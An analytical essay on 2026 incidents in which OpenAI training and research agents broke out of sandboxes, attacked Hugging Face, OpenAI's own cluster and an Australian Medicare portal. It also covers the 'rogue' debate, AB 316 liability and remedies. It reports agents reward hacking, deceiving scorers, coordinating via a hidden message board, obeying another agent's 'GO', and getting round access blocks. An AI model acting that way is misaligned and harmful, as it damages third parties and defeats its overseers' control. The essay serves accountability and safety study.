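A separate technical report by OpenAI traces the trouble back to May. During training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents but had no internet access, which made the task unintentionally impossible. The agent tried to break out through the software installation service and failed, but it left a file there. Four days later, another agent used the same service to leave a note asking for a missing file. Other agents soon found the note and wrote their own.

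OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded agents for breaking into systems. One task asked an agent to make a post on a practice website show a certain update time, but the website had no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time, and the grader gave it a positive reward. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. This is ordinary reward hacking, except that the agents were also learning to tamper with computer systems.

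OpenAI staff had several chances to notice what the agents were doing. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting unauthorised internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led other staff to the board, but they advised that the test could continue. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the installation service, and OpenAI's repair accidentally wiped the board. Testing resumed on 7 July, before the company's security leaders understood what the messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed and failed to act on.

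OpenAI also ran the tests without many of its usual precautions. It had monitors that check agents' reasoning for signs of misconduct but didn't use them here. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It also left out the instructions and controls it uses with ChatGPT. In a test it designed afterwards, restoring those instructions and the software that runs them could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure.

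These failures explain how the attack could happen and why it lasted so long, but not why the agents attacked anything. An unmonitored agent in a faulty sandbox would have done no harm if it had no reason to cheat. OpenAI's choices also help explain why these agents had a reason, because the company gave them impossible tasks after training that had sometimes rewarded them for getting around such obstacles. An account of the company can therefore include the agents' goal as something the company helped produce.

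### The Medicare portal

According to The Irish Times' *Humans must always be responsible for AI*, the agent that got into the Medicare portal was an internal research agent that OpenAI had asked to gather public information about spending on medicines. It wasn't taking a hacking test. When the portal blocked its requests, the agent tried a series of other approaches. It got in on 18 June and reached both public and non-public files.

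OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, while reviewing old tests after the Hugging Face incident. It didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it sent an email to a publicly listed address. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) quotes him saying the models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to". He also said OpenAI should have handled its response better.

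The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) adds that Kwon called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated". OpenAI said the agent had seen no personal health records. Kwon promised immediate notice of any future breach and a review of tests going back to November 2025. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak* says he admitted the company had treated the matter as technical.

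"Accidental" is a reasonable description of OpenAI's part, since nobody there seems to have wanted the agent to enter the portal. But it is an odd word for what the agent did, because someone who tries one door after another until one opens hasn't entered the building by accident, even if their employer is surprised.

We know much less about this agent's motive than about those of the agents at Hugging Face. METR's investigation didn't cover it, and the public accounts describe its behaviour without quoting its reasoning, so we can reasonably infer only that the refusal didn't stop it. It may have wanted a high score, or to finish the job, or to give the user exactly the information they had asked for. Any of these could lead an agent to look for a way round a block if it didn't care enough about permission.

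OpenAI's conduct is easier to judge. The agent had nothing to do with the company's taking 30 days to send an email.

### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Many news reports said that the agents had "gone rogue". Anika Collier Navaroli objects to this description in *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026). She compares the agents to a young relative who connected an iPad to a hotel's Wi-Fi, having learned on an earlier holiday that the password needed only a surname and a room number. It would be absurd to say that the child had escaped containment. Navaroli cites the Associated Press, which warned journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". She has argued that describing machines in human terms hides the responsibility of the people who design them.

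Her example supports the Associated Press's advice less than it might seem to. She attributes the child's success to pattern recognition and "a ton of motivation", so her explanation relies on motive. The child also may not have known that anyone would mind, whereas many of the agents wrote that their actions were outside their task.

The Irish Times column compares people who blame AI to Basil Fawlty, the hotel owner in a 1970s British comedy, who thrashes his car with a branch when it breaks down. It says we might as well blame a bullet for a shooting. But unlike an AI agent, a bullet can't try another route when something blocks its path. The column's comparison with an employee is much better. If an employee had broken into the portal, it says, we would ask only how to divide the blame between that person and their superiors. We can hold an employer responsible without denying that the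 employee had reasons for acting.

The column also says that all the earlier incidents happened while companies were deliberately testing their models' hacking abilities. OpenAI's technical report contradicts this with an incident from May, when an agent looking for a protein database file during training used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential. The Medicare agent was therefore less of an exception than the column suggests.

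*The 'War Games' Problem* (2026), an article by a technology law scholar in Homeland Security Newswire, argues that if people don't specify the limits of what software may do, they shouldn't be surprised when it tries everything to achieve its goal. The title refers to the 1983 film in which a teenager starts what he thinks is a game on a military computer that can launch nuclear missiles.

This is a poor description of the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI did specify limits. Its instructions allowed only one method, and it had tried to block internet access and communication between agents. The agents often noted that they were exceeding these limits. The argument is still partly right, because the instructions presented the limit on methods as a condition for passing, and the agents treated it that way and looked for ways to appear to have met it. An agent that obeys a rule only to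 get a good score will stop obeying it if it thinks it can fool the scorer.

The claim may be true of the Medicare agent. The Irish Times column says that an agent would naturally hack if nobody had told it not to, but this doesn't show what OpenAI had told the Medicare agent. Kwon's statement doesn't show this either, since an agent can do something it wasn't directed to do whether or not anyone has forbidden it. The portal had refused the agent's requests, which was a kind of limit, but OpenAI hadn't set it.

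The law scholar has a stronger case in complaining that the word "rogue" makes companies seem helpless. OpenAI's own findings about its monitors and the ChatGPT controls show that the company could have done a great deal.

Other people think the agents' behaviour was alarming however we describe it. In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the three investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last one we get. OpenAI also uses the phrase "warning shot", and says that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. A company has an obvious interest in saying that "no human directed" what its product did, which is the kind of excuse Timaite and Castelle warned about. But OpenAI admits its own failures in the same document, so the agents can hardly be its only excuse.

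The evidence supports this warning if "loss of control" means that agents got past their restrictions and did serious things that nobody had asked for. After Hugging Face shut them out, agents spent several more days attacking OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. The evidence doesn't show that they wanted to be free of human control. METR saw little effort to hide from people, and its agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Something can be out of control without wanting to be, like a lorry whose brakes have failed. The agents were more worrying than the lorry because they actively searched for ways round whatever was meant to stop them.

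"Rogue" can mean that an agent exceeded its instructions, that nobody could have stopped it, or that it had turned against its makers. The agents at Hugging Face clearly exceeded their instructions. OpenAI could probably have stopped them much earlier, and there is little sign that they had turned against it. A journalist could avoid the argument over the word by writing that the agents attacked another company while trying to cheat on a test.

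### Responsibility under California's AB 316

Courts can decide who should pay without settling any of this. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI in California for the cost of repairing its systems, AB 316 would prevent OpenAI from arguing in its defence that the agents had acted on their own. The law removes only that defence, so Hugging Face would still have to prove its case, for example by showing that OpenAI had been careless. OpenAI could argue that it hadn't caused the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that others shared the blame, such as the users who left their credentials exposed. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes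 Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying that he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, but a negligence claim doesn't require malice.

AB 316 doesn't settle whether an AI can have a motive. Its definition of AI covers systems with different degrees of autonomy that work towards "explicit or implicit objectives", so it doesn't treat them as passive objects like bullets. A judge could hold OpenAI responsible whether they agreed with METR about what the agents were trying to do or thought that machines never try to do anything.

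Evidence about motive could still matter in such a case, because it affects what a developer should have foreseen. A developer that had watched its agents cheat whenever they met an impossible task would struggle to claim that it was surprised when they cheated again.

### What each explanation predicts and recommends

On 7 July, someone who knew everything that anyone at OpenAI knew might have thought that the agents wanted above all to pass. That person would have correctly expected trouble on the impossible tasks and attempts to deceive whatever the agents thought was scoring them. They probably wouldn't have expected agents to give up their own attempts for one another's benefit, and they couldn't have predicted whether anyone would notice in time.

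Someone who considered only how OpenAI worked would have expected an incident in an internal test before one in ChatGPT, because the test lacked the usual monitors. They would also have expected a slow response, having seen staff let a test continue in June. They would have been right about Hugging Face and roughly right about Medicare. But they would have had no reason to expect agents to keep going for days after they already had the flag, or to take an interest in Hugging Face. If they had thought the danger lay in unspecified limits, the wording of the instructions would have falsely reassured them.

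Such predictions are easy to make afterwards, so a fairer comparison would use a case whose result nobody knows yet. Suppose OpenAI ran the same test with the same poor monitoring, but convinced the agents that the scorer checked only the flag. If the agents wanted to pass, nearly all of them should submit the flag and stop. They would still be cheating, but would have no reason to break into another company. Someone who knew only about the monitoring would have no reason to expect them to act differently from before.

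If the agents' goals are the problem, developers should change how they train agents. OpenAI says it is adding graders that judge how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did, and that reward it for recognising a broken task or stopping safely. It is also training agents to distrust unauthorised instructions, after one agent overcame its doubts about running code on Hugging Face's systems because another agent had posted the word "GO". METR wants independent researchers to look for the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, the researchers would investigate whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably remove the cause.

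If the company's practices are the problem, it needs better isolation and monitoring, and clearer rules about who can stop a test. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The Irish Times column calls for a law requiring companies to report breaches, and Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support this.

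The changes to company practice can work even if everyone is wrong about what the agents want, but they may not be enough for a company that runs so many agents. If 10% of 20,000 agents would attack infrastructure under the conditions of July, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 20 that would. In July, a single agent started the main message board, and more than 50 others joined it within a few hours.

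Changes to training have a different weakness. A grader can penalise only the cheating it detects, so it might teach agents to cheat less visibly. The agents at Hugging Face were already trying to do that. Developers would need good monitoring to find out whether the new training had worked.

Both explanations are reasons to repair or remove impossible tasks. Doing so would remove much of the agents' reason to cheat, and only the people who run the tests can do it. It wouldn't have helped with the Medicare agent, which ran into its obstacle on an ordinary website. Developers can't remove every obstacle of that kind, so their agents also have to learn when to give up.
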